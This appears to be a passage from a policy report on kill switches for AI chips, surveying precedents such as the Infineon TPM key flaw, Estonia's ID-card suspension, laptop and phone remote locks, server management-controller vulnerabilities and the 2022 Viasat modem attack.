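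Microsoft said in 2003 that a hacker who physically extracted a chip's keys would compromise only that machine, so nobody could "break once, break everywhere". This was reasonable for physical extraction, because every chip had different keys. But the chips shared the software that generated those keys, and researchers found that a mistake in it had weakened the keys on a billion chips.

A firmware update does not strengthen keys that the old firmware has already made. Microsoft's *Vulnerability in TPM could allow Security Feature Bypass* (2017) therefore told customers to update and then enrol again in each security service that relied on the TPM. A day after its first notice, Microsoft (2017) clarified that BitLocker was at risk only on PCs with the older 1.2 version of the TPM.

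### Estonia suspends its identity cards

Estonia depended on the chips more than most countries. About 800,000 identity cards had the flaw in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians used the cards to log in and sign documents for nearly 5,000 public and private services, so anyone who computed a card's private key could have impersonated its holder.

Researchers told Infineon about the vulnerability on 1 February 2017, but Estonian officials understood the problem only when the researchers contacted them directly on 30 August. Austria had voided affected certificates in June and notified other countries, but Estonian officials at first decided that the notice did not concern their card, according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*. The card's manufacturer later said that it had also warned them in June, which the officials disputed.

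Engineers soon realized that they could move each card to new keys without replacing it, because the card also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw did not affect. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, a company that worked on the repair, explains that most of the time went into writing and testing the card's software, adapting the remote-update system, and changing the services that had to accept the new signatures. The update was ready on 25 October, and technical problems appeared as soon as large numbers of people began to install it.

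On 3 November the government suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards. It had no evidence that anyone had stolen an identity this way, according to the prime minister's statement in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*, but it judged that the threat had become real. Cardholders could not use their cards for online services until they updated the cards at home or at a police service point. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that about 330,000 cards had been updated a month later, although the police had extended opening hours and set up counters in shopping centres. Updating continued until 31 March 2018, seven months after Estonia learned of the flaw and fourteen months after Infineon did.

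This was a fairly good outcome. Estonia could update cards over the internet and suspend certificates and later restore them, whereas other countries had revoked theirs permanently. Some people could also use a separate identity service on their mobile phones, although it had only 160,000 users by December. An article quoted in *Lessons Learned from the Estonian National ID Security Flaw* (Schneier on Security, 2017) recommended relying less on a single identity platform and building more capacity to update and replace cards.

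Researchers later broke other TPMs. *TPM-FAIL* (2019) described how an attacker could recover private keys by measuring small differences in how long a TPM took to sign, sometimes over a network. In *faulTPM* (2023), researchers with physical access to a PC disturbed the voltage of AMD's security processor, extracted a secret unique to that chip and used it to expose everything the TPM protected. Safford had said in 2002 that the original chips were not built to resist timing analysis or attacks on the hardware. Anderson had expected attacks to become much harder once the TPM moved inside the main processor, where AMD put it, but thought a determined opponent would still succeed.

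AI chips with an off-switch would probably share a design for checking licences, for the same cost reasons that so many products used Infineon's software. RIA concluded that Estonia would have suffered far more if its cards had not already contained a second kind of cryptography. A chip with only one signature method, fixed in read-only memory, could not switch to another. Estonia could also protect its services during the repair, because they rejected signatures from suspended cards. A chip that checks its own licences offline would keep accepting forged ones until somebody replaced it.

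## Remote locks on stolen laptops and phones

Remote locks on stolen laptops and phones are the everyday technology most similar to a chip kill switch. Intel built one into its laptop chips that combined a shutdown command with a dead man's switch. Apple built a different kind into the iPhone in 2013, and phone theft then fell in several large cities. Both locks protected the device's buyer.

### Intel's poison pill

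Intel Anti-Theft Technology was a set of functions in the chipset and firmware of many laptops from about 2010. According to a 2011 Intel brief, it worked only after someone activated it and subscribed to a service. Home users did this through an account with the security company McAfee, and in companies the IT department usually did it.

The owner of a missing laptop could tell the service to send it a "poison pill", a coded message that locked it. The locked laptop would show only the owner's contact details when switched on. Sony told customers that the command would take effect the next time the laptop synchronized with Intel's server over the internet. A new version for Intel's early 2011 processors could also receive the pill as an encrypted and authenticated text message, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's vPro Core CPUs Can Take SMS ''Poison Pill''*. Siles (2010), in *Intel's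 new processors have a remote kill switch (Anti-Theft 3.0)*, compared it to the remote locks phones already had.

A stolen laptop kept offline would never receive the pill, so Intel added a hardware timer that locked the laptop if it didn't contact the service within a number of days chosen by the owner. In 2011, the testing company Principled Technologies tried this with a scenario in which a thief took a device holding patient records and never connected it. The timer stopped the operating system from loading, and the owner could later restore access with a password. McAfee's *Intel® Anti-Theft Service Help* describes a setting on the owner's web page for people going on holiday, presumably because an unused laptop can miss its check-ins too.

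Entering too many wrong passwords or removing the hard disk could also trigger the lock. Because the lock was in the laptop's hardware, reinstalling Windows or fitting a new disk did not remove it.

The lock could also protect files. Disk-encryption software could require both the user's passphrase and a piece of data that Intel kept in a restricted part of the chipset. The poison pill hid this data, so a thief who knew the passphrase still couldn't open the disk. Moving the disk to another laptop didn't help, because the data stayed in the original chipset. The pill erased nothing, so an owner who recovered the laptop could enter a reactivation code and regain access to the laptop and its files.

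Intel also suggested that companies use the lock against dismissed or disgruntled employees. Here the person holding the laptop is the adversary, as a smuggler would be with an AI chip. But the employer owns the laptop and can set up the lock before handing it over.

Intel required its Anti-Theft technology in every Ultrabook, its brand of thin consumer laptops. Computerworld's *Ultrabooks have Intel Anti-Theft tech, yawn* asked what the lock added if the disk was already encrypted. Intel answered that passphrases leak and that a laptop nobody can use is hardly worth stealing. It put a yellow sticker on protected machines to warn thieves, but its brief gave no figures showing that theft had fallen.

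Intel ended its Anti-Theft Service on 31 March 2015, when all subscriptions expired, and stopped supporting it at the end of that year. Some laptops were still locked. Intel's *Error Message*, a help page last reviewed in September 2023, covers a laptop that reports an attack and refuses to start, and refers its owner to McAfee or the laptop's manufacturer. On Intel's forum, a user called aalat1 wrote that he could not open important files on a locked Sony laptop and that McAfee no longer supported the product. Intel told him to check with McAfee. This is one unverified complaint, and a thief could have written the same message, which is part of why support staff have trouble deciding whom to help.

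An authority that licenses AI chips could also lose its funding or interest while chips still depend on it. It could send a final message that permanently unlocks every chip. That would protect honest owners, but it would also unlock chips that smugglers had kept in the hope of such a message.

### Computrace and LoJax

Absolute Software sold a tracking service called Computrace, later LoJack, that was designed to survive a thief's attempts to remove it. Many manufacturers shipped laptops with an Absolute module in the firmware, inactive until the owner switched it on. *LoJax* (2018), a report by the Slovak security company ESET, describes how the system worked in about 2008.

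1. When the laptop starts, the firmware module writes a small program to the Windows disk.
2. Windows runs this program, which checks whether the full tracking software is present. If it isn't, the program downloads it from Absolute's server.
3. The full software reports the laptop's location and helps with its recovery.

A thief who wipes the disk deletes the small program, but the firmware writes it back at the next start. Absolute later combined this program with Intel's lock. eWEEK reported that on ThinkPads with both, an IT department could set the laptop to shut down after a long disconnection or repeated failed log-ins. *PC-Disable Delivers Intelligent Client-Side Protection for Lost or Stolen Notebooks* describes how a one-time token from the IT department would restore the laptop.

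By 2014, researchers had documented a serious weakness in the small program, which never verified that it was talking to Absolute. It read the server's address from settings that it did not check for changes. Only a one-byte key hid those settings, and the key was the same in every copy ESET examined. Anyone who could already change system files on the computer could redirect the program to another server, which could then make it run anything.

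A hacking group that ESET calls Sednit and others call Fancy Bear was doing this by early 2017. The US Justice Department has blamed the group for hacking the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election. The group took a copy of Absolute's small program from 2008 and changed a few tens of bytes, mainly the server address. Many antivirus products had approved the genuine program, so the altered version was less likely to raise an alarm. ESET named the altered version LoJax and found it mostly at government bodies in the Balkans and in Central and Eastern Europe.

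On at least one computer, the attackers also added a firmware module that reinstalled LoJax on the disk each time the machine started. To ESET's knowledge, nobody had previously found such an implant in real use on a modern PC. The attackers needed control of the computer before they could install the module. Their tool worked only where the manufacturer had misconfigured the firmware's write protection, or where the chipset was older than a design Intel introduced around 2008.

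The attackers brought their own copy of Computrace and their own firmware module, so they didn't need Computrace to be active on a victim's laptop. They didn't take over Absolute's servers, and ESET reported no break-in at the company. Absolute said in May 2018 that recent versions of its software did not have the weaknesses. Most victims probably had only the altered program, without a firmware implant. LoJax could download further malware, but ESET never saw it do so.

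LoJax shows that attackers can reuse the techniques that make a remote lock effective, but it is poor evidence that criminals will hijack the lock's central servers. Absolute needed a program that survived a disk wipe and that security software left alone, and a spy wants the same things. If makers of AI chips add a supervisory layer that the owner's security tools can't inspect or remove, an intruder who got into it would also be hard to find.

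ESET (2018) also corrected its report on 9 October 2018 to say that a PC's Secure Boot does not protect against this implant. Secure Boot on these machines began its checks from code in the firmware's own memory, which the attackers had rewritten. It could reject a malicious operating-system loader but did not check the firmware itself. Intel's Boot Guard starts its checks in the processor, much as Nvidia's H100 starts from read-only memory, and a correctly configured machine with Boot Guard would not have started with the implant in place. Without Boot Guard, the victim had to rewrite the firmware by hand or replace the motherboard.

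### Activation Lock and the laws of 2014

Apple released Activation Lock in September 2013 as part of iOS 7, its phone operating system. When an owner turns on the feature for finding a lost iPhone, Apple's servers record that the phone belongs to that owner's account, and erasing the phone doesn't change that record. An erased phone must contact Apple before anyone can use it again. If the servers still link it to an account, they won't activate it without that account's password.

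An erased phone stays unusable until it reaches Apple's server, so disconnecting it doesn't help a thief. The lock resembles a dead man's switch in this way, but Apple checks only at set-up. If Apple's servers fail for a day, people can't set up phones, but the hundreds of millions already in use keep working.

At first, owners had to turn on Apple's lock themselves. It became the default with iOS 8 in September 2014, according to PYMNTS. Samsung introduced a similar feature, Reactivation Lock, in 2013.

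In June 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, formed Secure Our Smartphones, a campaign for remote locks on phones. London's mayor, Boris Johnson, later joined them as a co-chair. Minnesota passed the first state kill-switch law in May 2014. According to MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014), a phone complied if its owner could download an anti-theft function, and a writer at The Verge called the law toothless. California's governor signed a stronger law on 25 August. Fortune (2014) reported that it required the function to be built in and on by default, and according to eWEEK, phones had to prompt their owners to enable it during set-up. The Sustainable Electronics Initiative noted that both laws took effect on 1 July 2015.

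The Christian Science Monitor's *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law* distinguished the "soft" switch in Minnesota's law, which the rightful owner could reverse, from the "hard" one that Secure Our Smartphones wanted. By February 2015 the campaign was praising locks that an owner could undo after recovering the phone. With a permanent lock, owners who found their missing phones would have been unable to use them.

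### Theft before and after

The campaign's three leaders published police figures in February 2015. Inquirer's *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London due to kill switches* reproduces most of them, and CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* adds the figure for all robberies and thefts in San Francisco.

| City | What police counted | All phones | iPhones | All such crime |
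|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Phone robberies, January 2013 to December 2014 | −16% | −25% | Not given |
| San Francisco | Robberies and thefts, 2013 to 2014 | −27% | −40% | −22% |
| London | Smartphone thefts from the person, year to October 2013 against year to October 2014 | −40% | Not given | Not given |

These are simple before-and-after comparisons, published by people who had campaigned for the locks. In San Francisco, robberies and thefts of all kinds fell 22% from 2013 to 2014, while those involving a smartphone fell 27%. Most of the fall in phone crime could therefore have had some cause that reduced robbery and theft in general. Because the total includes phone crimes, the gap between phone crime and other robbery and theft is somewhat wider than five percentage points, but it is much smaller than the 27% in the headlines.

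The comparison between brands is more persuasive. Better policing or a stronger economy should reduce crime against all brands about equally, yet iPhone crime fell considerably further than crime involving other phones in both American cities. Some thieves may have switched to other brands, but total phone crime also fell, so they can't all have done so.

London's claims are harder to follow. The campaign announced that the monthly number of stolen phones had halved since September 2013, leaving 20,000 fewer victims a year. That implies a starting figure of about 40,000 a year. But the Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) gives a figure of almost 100,000 phones reported stolen to the Metropolitan Police in 2013, so the campaign was probably counting only some kinds of theft. Police data for 2015 show just over 70,000, so theft on this broader count still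 fell by about 30% in two years. The Behavioural Insights Team, which analysed the data for the Home Office, put the fall between 2014 and 2015 at about 20%. Johnson gave part of the credit to police enforcement.

Surveys include thefts that victims never reported to the police. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7% in 2013/14 to 1.2% in 2014/15, the largest drop in ten years of surveys. In *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), the Home Office concluded that the new security features had probably played a significant part, but said it could not be certain. The rate was about 2% until 2008/09 and had already fallen once without these locks, and crime as a whole was falling too. In the United States, Consumer Reports estimated in *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) that thieves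 took 3.1 million phones in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, although its two surveys differed slightly.

The locks may have worked by making stolen phones worth less. Police intelligence in London indicated that iPhones lost value on the black market after iOS 7, as one would expect if buyers had begun to worry about getting a phone they couldn't use. Lower resale values could also protect people who had never turned on the lock, as long as thieves couldn't tell which phones had it. In the 2014/15 survey, only 21% of owners said they had installed an app to lock their phone remotely, although some people with a built-in lock may not have counted it.

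The iPhone's share of phone thefts in London rose slightly, from 56% in the Home Office's first analysis to 58.8% in 2015, though it should have fallen if the lock had made iPhones less attractive to thieves than other phones. Changes in which phones people owned could explain this, and other makers had added locks by then. The Home Office tried to allow for ownership by dividing each model's share of thefts where the thief could choose, such as a phone snatched from a table, by its share of thefts where he probably couldn't, such as a phone inside a stolen car. A ratio above 1 suggested that thieves were seeking out that model. By 2015, individual HTC and Samsung models had overtaken most iPhones on this ratio, but Apple was still the most targeted brand.

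The two state laws could not have directly caused any of the falls in phone theft before July 2015, because they were not yet in force. A Reuters report carried by NDTV attributed California's early decline to manufacturers that had already begun installing the locks. The threat of legislation may have led them to do so sooner. The locks probably reduced phone theft, but these figures don't show by how much.

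### London ten years later

The decline did not last in London. The Metropolitan Police counted about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, more than in 2015, although by then almost every new smartphone came with a lock. Many thieves now ride past on electric bikes and snatch phones that people are using. These phones are already unlocked, so the thief may reach the owner's banking apps before the owner can lock the phone from another device.

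Much of the trade in stolen phones goes abroad. In October 2025 the Metropolitan Police said it had broken up a network suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. When an owner reports a phone stolen, British mobile networks block its identification number, called an IMEI. Networks in many other countries don't use the same blocklist, so the phone can still work there. Activation Lock applies everywhere, but thieves send owners fake messages from Apple to trick them into giving up their passwords. If that fails, dealers can still take the phone apart and sell the screen, camera and circuit board components.

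In June 2025 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Apple and Google why they did not use IMEI numbers to bar stolen phones from their online services worldwide. Such a block would work even if the owner had never turned on a lock or the thief had removed it. But the companies would have to decide which reports to believe, because a malicious ex-partner or a dishonest seller could report a phone as stolen to disable it. Activation Lock mostly avoids this decision by relying on the owner's password.

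Apple has also tried to make parts from stolen iPhones less valuable. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, an iPhone can detect certain components taken from a locked phone and will not fully calibrate them, so a thief can still sell them but for less.

### When the owner is the adversary

A phone's owner turns on the lock before the phone is stolen, but an AI chip's buyer may be planning to break the export rules from the day of delivery. Such a buyer won't turn on an optional lock or install an update that adds one. Nvidia rejects the comparison with phones for a related reason, that phone locks are optional and under the user's control. A law like Minnesota's, which required only that the owner be able to download the lock, would do nothing against a smuggler. The lock would have to be active when the chip left the factory, and only the maker or an authority could be able to release it.

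The comparison with laptops and phones works much better for chips stolen from a lawful data centre. The operator could register its chips and report any that were missing, and it would want the lock to keep working. It might even pay for the lock without a law requiring one, as companies paid for Computrace. Its main worry would be that a false report or a mistake at the server could stop thousands of its own chips.

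Even a compulsory version of Activation Lock would miss a common way to smuggle chips. Apple checks a phone after it has been erased, which a thief usually has to do before selling it. A front company could activate its chips in a permitted country and later ship them to a forbidden one without resetting them. To catch this, the chips would have to keep checking in, as laptops with Intel's timer did.

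AI chips should be less profitable to dismantle than phones. A phone's screen can be resold for use in any other phone of that model, whereas most of an AI chip's value is in the processor and the memory bonded next to it. A locked chip therefore has few parts worth saving if the lock is inside the processor, but if the lock is a separate component, someone might move the processor to a board without one. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose would sit beside the AI chip, so the AI chip would have to be designed not to run without it.

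A working AI chip also sells for tens of thousands of dollars, many times the price of a stolen phone. A dealer who struggles to unlock a stolen iPhone will probably just sell its screen. Someone with a warehouse of locked AI chips could afford to hire a laboratory to break the lock, and if the chips share a flaw, the cost of finding it would be spread across all of them.

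## Management processors in PCs and servers

Intel's laptop lock ran in the chipset, so it worked whatever state Windows was in. Many business PCs and almost all servers contain a more general device of this kind, called a management processor. It is a small second computer that an administrator can reach over a network and use to control the main one.

When a server's operating system crashes, software running under it can't restart the server, and the administrator may be in another city. The management processor keeps working, so the administrator can use it to turn the power off and on, watch the machine start, and reinstall the operating system if necessary. *Intel's zero-day problem* (Yates, 2017) notes that it replaces a networked keyboard, screen and mouse as well as a remotely operated power strip. Operators often manage thousands of servers at once, and *The Eavesdropping System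 in Your Computer* (Schneier, 2013) lists lower costs for staff and availability among the reasons management processors are popular.

### The engine and the controller

On PCs with Intel processors, the management processor is the Intel Management Engine, a microcontroller inside the chip that connects the main processor to other components. Almost all communication between the processor and external devices passes through that chip, so the engine can access almost all the data on the computer, according to LWN's *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode (Positive Technologies)*. Intel's remote-management software for the engine, Active Management Technology (AMT), comes mainly on business PCs.

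Servers usually have a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate chip on the motherboard. HPE's version is called iLO, and Dell's is called iDRAC. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a presentation by a co-founder of the security company runZero, describes a BMC as a machine with its own processor, memory, storage, operating system and user accounts. The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts before the server does and stays on after the server shuts down, until someone cuts the mains power.

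Anyone who logs in to the controller can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard, start it from a different disk image, replace its firmware or switch it off. The operating system can't prevent this, and security software running on it usually can't detect an intruder in the controller. Some controllers can also read the server's memory. In 2019 researchers used an HPE controller to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. An attacker could use the same access to steal data.

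AI servers have these controllers too, and Nvidia's recent systems have another management controller for the board that holds the AI chips. In September 2025, the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) recorded a flaw that could let an administrator of the BMC take over the board's controller. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-23337* rates the flaw 6.7 on CVSS, the industry's ten-point severity scale. An attacker would first need administrative access to the BMC, but that may not be hard to get. Nvidia's own security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and developed nine working exploits, according to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*.

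### Logins that needed no password

In mid-February 2017, researchers studying Intel's Management Engine found a way to log in to Active Management Technology (AMT) without the password, as they recount in *Silent Bob is Silent*. Intel published the flaw, CVE-2017-5689, on 1 May. CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* lists firmware versions 6 to 11.6 as vulnerable and dates the affected platforms from 2008 to 2017. Cybersecurity Help's *#VU6397 Privilege escalation in Intel Manageability Firmware* rates its severity 8.8 out of 10.

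An attacker on the network could only use the flaw on PCs where someone had switched AMT on. CERT-EU therefore overstated the danger when it repeated a claim that every Intel platform with AMT from those years had a remotely exploitable hole. On PCs with AMT on, neither a strong password nor a Windows update gave any protection. Secure boot didn't help either, because the vulnerable firmware was Intel's own and correctly signed. Owners needed new firmware, which PC makers had to distribute for their own models, and Intel published a guide for those who couldn't install it yet.

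A similar mistake later turned up in servers. AMI supplies BMC software called MegaRAC to many server makers. The security company Eclypsium was studying AMI's fix for a 2023 flaw when it found another way to bypass the login remotely, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability*. When AMI issued patches in March 2025, more than 1,000 servers had MegaRAC software exposed to the internet. AMI gave the flaw, CVE-2024-54085, the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

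On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2024-54085, a baseboard management controller (BMC) flaw, to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. US federal agencies had until 16 July to apply the maker's remedy or stop using the product, according to NIST's *CVE-2024-54085*. A news story linked from that page describes the flaw as letting hackers "brick" servers, or make them unusable. An attacker who can do this effectively has a kill switch for other people's machines, although the catalogue does not record what attackers did with the flaw.

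### Implants that outlast repairs

Attackers who get into a management processor can also hide there. On 28 December 2021 Amnpardaz, a security company in Tehran, reported malware in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controller. It named the malware iLOBleed and said attackers had used it to wipe the servers of Iranian organizations, according to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*. The attacks dated back to 2020.

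The controller's firmware is stored on its own memory chip, so reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk did not remove iLOBleed. Updating the firmware didn't remove it either, because, as Moore explains, the implant simulated the update and stayed in place. This was possible because the controller reported its own version number, so an administrator who checked would have seen a successful update.

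SecurityWeek reported that nobody knew who was behind the attacks and that Amnpardaz shared little about the victims. HPE (2022) replied that it had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017 and that its newer controller, iLO 5, was not affected. But someone from Amnpardaz wrote in HPE Community's *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022) that the attacks had also reached fully patched servers, including newer ones, although the company had found the lasting implant only in iLO 4. It is therefore unclear whether prompt updates would have protected the victims.

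A controller that checks its firmware's signature at every start should reject an implant like iLOBleed, but the check can be faulty. In January 2025 the server maker Supermicro patched three flaws in the code that checked its BMC firmware. Ivanov (2025) describes how researchers at the security company Binarly bypassed one of these patches and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products that could defeat the controller's root of trust. An altered update file could cause the checking code to misidentify which parts the signature covered.

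The Hacker News (2025) lists severity scores of 6.6 and 6.4 for the two flaws. The scores are moderate because an attacker needs administrative access first, but with that access he could install firmware that survived ordinary repairs. Supermicro patched both flaws and knew of no attacks, according to SecurityWeek. It could correct its first fix because the checking code was stored in firmware rather than read-only memory.

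### GPU servers within reach of the internet

Operators are supposed to keep BMCs off the public internet, but many don't. In July 2026, the security company Lava reported 36,872 BMCs that answered from public addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Of these, 24,650 gave anyone who connected a value computed from an account's password, without requiring a login. An attacker could then test guesses against that value on their own computers, without causing failed logins that might raise an alarm. Lava judged that about a third of the passwords could be recovered using public word lists or known factory formats.

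Researchers described this weakness in 2013. It remains because IPMI 2.0, the standard that most of these controllers use for remote commands, requires the controller to send the value, so a maker can't remove the weakness and still follow the standard.

Lava also tested two controllers at a US company that rents out GPU servers and whose published policy allows such tests. Both still had passwords in the factory format. Supermicro, which made the boards, gives every server a different password, but eight graphics processors could try every possible password in about an hour. The researchers stopped once they had the passwords and reported the problem the same day. The provider then closed off the access. Supermicro said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware.

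In August, Moore presented 123 confirmed flaws in management devices and rated nine of them critical and 14 high. Most require a valid login, but four chains of flaws let an attacker gain administrator access without one. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists products from HPE, Dell, Supermicro, AMI and Fujitsu among those affected. Moore also measured how many devices an attacker could get into without a password, on the internet and in a sample of private networks.

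| | Public internet | Private networks |
|---|---|---|
| Management devices found | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| No password needed, flaws known before | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| No password needed, with the new flaws | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Give out a password-derived value before login | 18.6% | 47.4% |

Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*, reporting on a later version of the talk, gives higher starting figures of about 8% and 12%, so the size of the jump is uncertain. Counts of exposed devices also need some caution, because about 22% of the hosts that answered Moore's internet scan were decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers.

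Security was worse on private networks than on the internet. Moore attributes this partly to survivor bias, presumably because attackers or owners have already dealt with many of the weakest devices on the internet. An intruder who gets into a company's network by some other route may therefore find the management controllers easy to take over.

According to Network World, some of the affected devices control a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password. In GPU clouds, a customer who rents a whole server may still share the provider's management network with other customers. One compromised controller could in theory give an attacker a route to the other customers' machines, according to Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers*. The encryption on newer AI chips may protect a customer's data from such an attacker, but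 the attacker could still turn off the power.

### A way to switch off Intel's engine

Some customers wanted PCs without a working management engine. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, published in August 2017 by researchers at the security company Positive Technologies, describes a hidden setting that shuts down the engine after it has prepared the hardware and the main processor has started. According to The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017), the setting was named after the High Assurance Platform, a security framework developed by the NSA.

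Intel confirmed the discovery and said that equipment makers had requested the setting for customers evaluating the US government programme, as Help Net Security's *Researchers figured out how to disable the Intel ME controller* (2017) reports. Intel had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

This suggests that some buyers with government connections didn't want to rely on Intel's assurances. It isn't evidence that the NSA knew of a back door in the engine, because a cautious buyer who has no use for remote management can reduce risk by turning it off, and the AMT flaw had just shown why. Intel had not told its other customers, whose PCs had the same engine, that the setting existed.

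Even the favoured buyers could not remove the engine completely, because the PC needs it to start. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to the mailing list of coreboot, an open firmware project, Pearson (2017) objected that the setting only limited the engine and that attackers could still exploit the parts that remained.

If AI chips had a compulsory off-switch, American security agencies would probably want an exemption for their own chips. Foreign buyers would have good reason to ask why they should accept hardware that those agencies had refused. An exemption could also help smugglers, who might find the hidden setting that disables the off-switch, as Positive Technologies found Intel's.

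### Isolation, signatures and open designs

The standard defence is to put management controllers on a separate network that only a few administrators can reach. This would have kept outsiders away from the AMT and MegaRAC logins even before the patches came out. In June 2023, CISA and the NSA published guidance on protecting BMCs, and CISA ordered federal agencies to take exposed management interfaces off the internet within 14 days.

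Keeping a BMC isolated can be difficult. Many servers have one network socket that the BMC shares with the main system, and if the settings reset, the BMC may join whatever network the cable leads to. Network World therefore recommends a separate socket and cable for management. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether the infrastructure team or the security team is responsible for protecting BMCs.

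Several open designs would let outsiders inspect this layer. OpenTitan, which Google and its partners announced in 2019, is a design for a separate security chip that can check a machine's firmware before it runs. Caliptra does a similar job inside a larger chip, such as a processor or GPU. Buyers can examine how both of these roots of trust work, which addresses some of the suspicion about Intel's closed engine. OpenBMC is open firmware for the controller itself. It runs on Supermicro's newest servers, Nvidia's BlueField networking cards, and machines at Google and other large cloud companies.

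OpenBMC is open source but has still had serious flaws. In 2021, Google's security researchers found a login bypass with a severity score of 10.0. Moore's team found another, which let an attacker log in as any user. runZero disclosed critical flaws of this kind on 15 September 2026 in todb's *Lights Out* (2026). As with Infineon's key-generating software, one mistake affects every product that shares the code. A root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra would not have prevented these flaws, because the faulty code was genuine.

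Keeping the code secret would not have made it much safer. Moore's team also found flaws in closed firmware after using AI models to help analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. The models processed about 38 billion tokens (fragments of text or code) in a month. As this kind of analysis becomes cheaper, makers gain less by hiding their designs.

An operator could avoid all these risks by having no remote management, but this would be expensive. If each of 10,000 servers needed one forced restart a year, technicians would make about 27 trips to the racks every day. Servers would stay down for longer, and an urgent firmware repair would take weeks instead of hours. In a large AI cluster, one stopped server can hold up a job that runs on thousands of chips, so operators generally keep the controllers and try to protect them.

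### The operator's off-switch

Operators can therefore already switch off AI servers remotely. In 24 of the 25 product lines that Moore examined, the firmware lets a mid-level account without full administrator rights control the server's power. One person could use a script to send the shutdown command to thousands of servers. If a court or regulator ordered a company to stop its AI systems, a willing operator could comply within minutes.

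A smuggler who owns the servers could withhold the BMC's password or disconnect the management cable. The BMC usually controls the server's power and does not lock the AI chips, so the owner can turn the server on again or move the chips to another server. Servers also generally keep running if nobody can reach the BMC. To stop chips against their owner's wishes, an authority would need something the owner could not disconnect, such as the guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose.

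An intruder in the management network could use the same power-off command against the operator. If an AI company relied on its BMCs for emergency shutdown, the intruder could also lock out the administrators and keep the servers running. A technician on site could still cut the mains power.

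## The Viasat and CrowdStrike outages

An intruder in a data centre's management network could turn off every server there. In a similar attack in February 2022, intruders disabled more than 40,000 modems across Europe on Viasat's satellite internet network. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Both times the harmful message came from a source the devices were designed to accept, and the damage cut the connection normally used to deliver repairs.

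### An attack through Viasat's own controls

KA-SAT is a satellite that provides broadband in Europe and parts of the Middle East. The American company Viasat owned it in 2022, but Skylogic, a subsidiary of Viasat's former partner Eutelsat, still ran the network on the ground. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), attackers got in through a misconfigured VPN, a connection that lets staff reach an internal network from outside. They moved to the part of the network that operators used to manage customers' modems. From there, they sent commands to a large number of modems at once, overwriting data that each modem needed to join the network.

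Viasat called these commands "legitimate" because they were ordinary management functions. The modems accepted commands from the management network and had no way to check who was using it, so the attackers did not need to break into each modem.

Large numbers of modems began to drop off the network at about 04:15 UTC on 24 February, most of them within 45 minutes. Viasat's security chief, Mark Colaluca, said at a conference in 2023 that the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems, or between a third and two-fifths of them, according to CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault*.

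Viasat reported in 2022 that it had no evidence that the attackers had used its normal process for updating modems. But The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, on the same 2023 talk, describes how they reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send a program that wiped the modems' memory. The two accounts may be compatible, because someone who controls an update server can send files from it without following the normal process. Viasat also said in 2023 that it still did not know how the attackers had gained access to the VPN, and that it had considered whether an insider was involved.

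The attackers also tried to prevent recovery. For several weeks they flooded Viasat's servers with requests, more than 100,000 in one five-minute period, so that modems that had dropped off could not reconnect. Valentino, writing in the magazine *Aerospace America* later in 2022, quoted a Johns Hopkins University researcher who saw no evidence of the flood and pointed out that a wiped modem cannot send anything. That objection is weaker now, because Colaluca said the attackers had taken over thousands of other modems to send the requests.

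Ukraine's army was probably the main target. On 10 May 2022 Britain, the European Union, the United States and other allies blamed Russia. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was "almost certain" that Russia was responsible, according to the UK government's *Russia behind cyber-attack with Europe-wide impact an hour before Ukraine invasion*, which cites intelligence but does not publish it. The EU had never before attributed a cyberattack to the Russian state, according to Agence Europe's *EU condemns Russian attack on Ukrainian satellites on 24 February* (2022). Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out such operations, according to *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a summary by CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre.

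### Repairing or replacing the modems

According to Saunders and Colaluca's *Defending KA-SAT*, Viasat's engineers worked out in less than 36 hours that the attack had overwritten the modems' memory. Repairing the modems took much longer. Viasat found no damage to their electronics and reported that a factory reset would fully restore them, but the British government quoted the company as saying that tens of thousands of terminals "cannot be repaired".

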